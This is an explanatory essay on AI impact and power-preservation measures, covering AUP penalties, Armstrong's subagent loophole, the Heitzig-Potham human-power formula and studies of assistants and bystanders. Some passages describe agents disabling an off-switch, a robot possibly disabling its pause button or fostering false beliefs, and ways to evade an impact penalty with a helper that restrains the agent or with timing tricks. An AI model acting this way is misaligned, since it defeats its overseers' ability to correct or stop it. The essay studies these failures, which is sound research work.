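$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *s<sub>a</sub>* is the situation after the action, and *s*<sub>∅</sub> is the situation after waiting one step. The top line is the gain in future ability, with losses counted as 0. The bottom line is what the agent gives up by waiting.

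Suppose an agent earns 1 for each loaf it bakes, its oven bakes one loaf per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can bake now, or spend a step installing a second oven. One oven is worth 10 in total and two are worth 20, so the best plan at the start is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18. After baking a loaf, the best plan is still worth 18, just as it is after waiting, so baking incurs no penalty. Installing the oven raises the value to 20. The penalty is λ times this gain of 2, divided by the 1.8 lost by waiting a step, which comes to 1.11λ. If λ is above 7.2, 18 − 1.11λ is less than 10, so the agent keeps to one oven.

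This separates doing the task from preparing to do more of it, as Turner intended. But a high λ also rules out ordinary investment, such as the second oven, which harms nobody.

The scaling causes a worse problem. Suppose the agent could seize 100 ovens in a single step. The gain and the loss from waiting would both be 50 times larger, so the penalty would still be 1.11λ. Preventing the seizure would take a λ above 801. A designer who started with a very high λ and lowered it gradually would permit the seizure long before permitting the second oven. Penalizing each step gives some protection against a takeover that needs many steps, but a commenter noted that it also gives an agent a reason to concentrate its gains in a few steps.

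Turner tested the new penalty on the off-switch board. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas with the original learned version of AUP it did so at any λ up to 1. This was only one small board, and the new penalty doesn't apply to side effects that don't make the agent better at its task, as the escaped virus example showed.

### An auction

The settlement example works because the agent takes the land for itself. An auction shows what happens when an agent changes other people's positions but gains nothing itself. One loaf goes to the higher bidder. Alice has 8 tokens, Bob has 10, and neither wants anything but the loaf. The agent hands out grants from a fund that it isn't allowed to spend on its own goals.

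| Event | Alice's tokens | Bob's tokens | Total | Who can get the loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any grant | 8 | 10 | 18 | Bob |
| The agent gives Alice 5 | 13 | 10 | 23 | Alice |
| The agent gives both 5 | 13 | 15 | 28 | Bob |

In the second row, Bob loses the loaf although his balance hasn't changed. In the third, there are 10 more tokens than at the start, but nobody's prospects have changed. If the winner pays the loser's highest bid, Bob even has the same 2 tokens left over, because he pays 8 out of 10 before the grants and 13 out of 15 after them.

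The agent's options may not change in either case, so AUP can give both grants a penalty of 0. That penalty is right for the third row, but it doesn't account for Bob's loss in the second. If the agent were a bidder with 9 tokens and earned 2 more, it would outbid Bob, the value of its own loaf goal would rise from 0 to 1, and AUP would penalise it. The agent's options are therefore a reasonable stand-in for Bob's when the agent competes with him, but a poor one when it helps somebody else compete.

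Adding up people's options doesn't automatically fix this. One person can get the loaf before the grant to Alice, and one person can get it afterwards, so the total is 1 both times. To detect Bob's loss, a measure has to compare each person's options with the ones that person had before.

### Helpers that gain power for the agent

Giving money to Alice is harmless if she only wants bread. It matters more if the recipient is something the agent built to pursue the agent's goal. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent can get around an impact penalty by creating a second agent, or *subagent*.

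AUP penalises a difference between acting and waiting, so the agent can avoid the penalty by removing that difference. Suppose the baking agent builds a helper with the same goal of making loaves, and the helper first locks the agent in a cupboard. From then on, everything the agent tries has the same result as waiting, so its penalty is 0 at every step. The helper has no penalty, so it can buy or seize every oven in town.

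Building the helper would normally incur a penalty, because finishing it one step sooner brings forward all the loaves it will bake. Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent programs the helper to spend its first step restraining the agent if the helper is finished on time, and to start baking immediately if it is finished a step late. The loaves then arrive at the same time whether the agent works or pauses, so no step of the construction changes what the agent can attain.

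The agent can use the same trick without a helper. Attainable utility assumes that the agent will be free to follow the best plan, and anything that binds the agent in advance breaks this assumption. An agent could restrict itself with a well-placed boulder, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Turner broadly agreed that an agent that can restrict its own future actions can undermine the measure. In 2020, he estimated only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists.

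Each proposed repair has a drawback. Tracking the agent's own task, as in the oven example, blocks the machine that fools a substitute goal, but it leaves the timing trick working and hinders ordinary investment. Another proposal compares each action with a randomly chosen one instead of with waiting. Either the helper would then have to let the agent's choices matter, or most of those choices would have to lead to the same outcome, which an agent with many available actions could arrange. Rohin Shah discussed measuring power relative to simpler beliefs than the agent's own, so that gains it already expects would still count, but this discards some of what the agent knows about its plans. A designer could also count everything the helper owns as the agent's, as a cap on money might, but somebody would then have to look at the outside world again to trace which funds, programs and people are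 working for the agent.

### Estimating what a person can do

Researchers who measure people's options directly have mostly started from empowerment, the amount of influence someone's actions have on what happens next. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a 2020 method, AvE, that simulates random behaviour and measures how widely the final states vary. A 2024 method uses *effective empowerment*, which is based on how the person actually behaves rather than on the most influential way they could behave. Neither method requires an AI assistant to guess what the person wants.

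Heitzig and Potham bring goals back in. Each possible goal is an event that either happens or doesn't, and the robot estimates the probability *p<sub>h</sub>*(*g*) that person *h* would bring about event *g* if they wanted it. It then calculates

$$X_h = \sum_{g} p_h(g)^{2}, \qquad W_h = \log_2 X_h$$

*X<sub>h</sub>* is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve, and *W<sub>h</sub>*, the person's power in bits, is its base-2 logarithm. In the token shop, someone with no tokens can only watch the sunset, so *X* is 1 and power is 0 bits. With 2 tokens *X* is 3, and with 4 it is 4, or 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to certain outcomes. A choice between two sure outcomes gives *X* = 2, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results that can each be reached with probability 1/2, gives only 1.

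The probabilities account for human limits. The robot assumes people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and have their own expectations of one another. It also assumes they prepare for the worst thing the robot hasn't promised to avoid, which gives the robot a reason to make promises. Power in this sense is therefore closer to Sen's capabilities than to a bank balance. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes a similar approach and cites Sen as its inspiration.

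Because people make mistakes, giving them more options isn't always better. If a person chooses with accuracy β and each option serves a different goal, the squared formula is highest at about *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1 options, which is 19 when β is 3. This is more sensible than plain empowerment, which always favours adding another option. But in the same model, a person with 19 options gets the one they want only 53% of the time. With 5 options they would get it 83% of the time, and many people would prefer that.

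### Adding up people

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores like this:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_{h} \frac{1}{X_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

The robot tries to keep *U* high over time. The exponent η is slightly above 1, which discourages the robot from leaving people with very little power now in exchange for a lot later. The fractions make the robot averse to inequality, because an extra option reduces 1/*X* far more for someone with few options than for someone with many. If a person with 100 options loses one, the robot can make up for it by giving two to someone else who has 100, or five to someone who has 200.

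The formula also protects what Heitzig and Potham call a person's last binary choice. If Alice and Bob each have two options, their fractions are 1/2 each and add up to 1. If the robot takes away one of Bob's options, his fraction alone is 1, so no number of extra options for Alice can bring the total back down to 1.

This protection doesn't help Bob in the auction. Suppose each of them can also watch the sunset. Bob starts with two options and Alice with one, so the fractions add up to 1.5. The grant to Alice reverses their positions, but the sum stays at 1.5. Because the formula treats people as interchangeable, it doesn't penalize the swap. It also gives the right answer when both receive the grant, since nothing changes.

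In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot dividing money between two people will generally split it equally if each extra unit adds about the same number of bits. They think this is plausible for money that people can use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour. In the token shop, the robot would also split 4 tokens equally, because the fractions add up to 2/3 if each person gets 2 tokens and 1.25 if one person gets all 4. But if the shop sold only boat tickets, 2 tokens each would buy nothing and the sum would be 2. The robot would then give all 4 tokens to one person, because that would lower the sum to 1.5.

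So far, the only test of the method involves one simulated human, separated by a locked door from the rest of a small grid. The robot doesn't know where the human wants to go, and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This supports the method's measure of one person's power, but doesn't test its formula for combining the power of several people.

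### Training language models to leave choices to the user

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to assistants that suggest code. Its method, Empower, uses predictability to estimate how much choice the programmer has over the next piece of text. If a language model can easily guess that text, the programmer decides little by typing it, so the assistant should write it and stop where the text becomes hard to guess.

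In training, the method takes the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the user.

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on another language model's attempts to solve 4,138 programming problems. In the first tests, a language model also played the programmer, and it solved more problems with the Empower assistant than with any other they tried. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. The difference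 in how relevant they found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked it because it interrupted them less. In addition, how hard a choice is to predict sets only an upper limit on how much it matters. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "amount" may be hard to guess and make no difference to the program. The study is good evidence that an assistant can be more helpful by stopping sooner, but it doesn't establish that the method measures anyone's options well. It also involved one user at a time, so there was nobody else whose options the assistant could reduce.

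### What happens to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added somebody else. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander walk to their own goals while an assistant, trained only to help the user, moves boxes that can block the way. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often it was lower, with 100 layouts for each kind of assistant:

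| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to guess the user's goal and help |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made a significant difference only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant assumed in its planning that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

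AUP could miss much of the bystander's loss of influence because it tracks what the assistant can do. Relative reachability could also miss some of it, because a square may remain reachable in principle while the assistant decides when anyone gets there, so the bystander's own actions no longer have influence. The percentages count only how often the bystander lost influence, so a slight loss counts the same as a complete one.

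Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They looked at 106 layouts in which helping only the user had harmed the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They offer no rule for setting the weights and note that the assistant might not know what every bystander is able to do.

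### Whose goals, and who decides

Measures based on people's options also have the problem of worthless tokens. Heitzig and Potham want a wide list of possible goals, so that the robot needn't guess what anyone wants. Suppose Bob can arrange pebbles in 1,000 patterns and the list treats each pattern as a goal. Losing the loaf then takes him from 1,001 options to 1,000, and his fraction rises by about a millionth. With only the loaf and the sunset on the list, it rose by 1/2. The formula now barely protects his last real choice, because it counts every pebble pattern as another option. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw suitable goals from what language models have learned about people in general. That seems more promising than listing states, but somebody still has to decide that bread matters more than pebbles.

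People's goals also conflict, and a count of options doesn't show who has the better claim. An equal-weight sum ignores whether Bob has saved for months or Alice is hungry. Heitzig and Potham's formula helps whoever has fewer options, which is defensible as a general policy, but a user who pays for an assistant may not want it to favour strangers. Any choice of weights is political, including the choice to leave bystanders out.

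Someone must also decide which people to count. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, each additional person adds a fraction to a sum that lowers the world's score, however much power everyone has. This does no harm while the robot serves a fixed group, but a robot that could influence the size of the population would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human could cause problems on a very large scale.

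The charge of paternalism is harder to answer because some of the paternalism follows from the purpose of the measure. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the person is rational enough not to use them. It might encourage false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs help people cooperate. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually keep only the pause button working, since destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it believes it is helpful enough, it may disable the pause button too. AUP penalises an agent for making itself harder to switch off, at least when it looks far enough ahead, whereas this robot can justify doing so as a way to protect its users' options.

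Smaller decisions raise the same issue. Suppose a woman asks the robot to lock her savings away until she retires. She would have fewer options until then, so the robot has a reason to delay. Heitzig and Potham predict that it would ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible and then obey, because an order that never works isn't an option. In a simple model where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask twice. That seems reasonable if it prevents a serious mistake. But the number of questions depends on the robot's estimate of how often she is wrong, and the formula includes no way for her to dispute that estimate.
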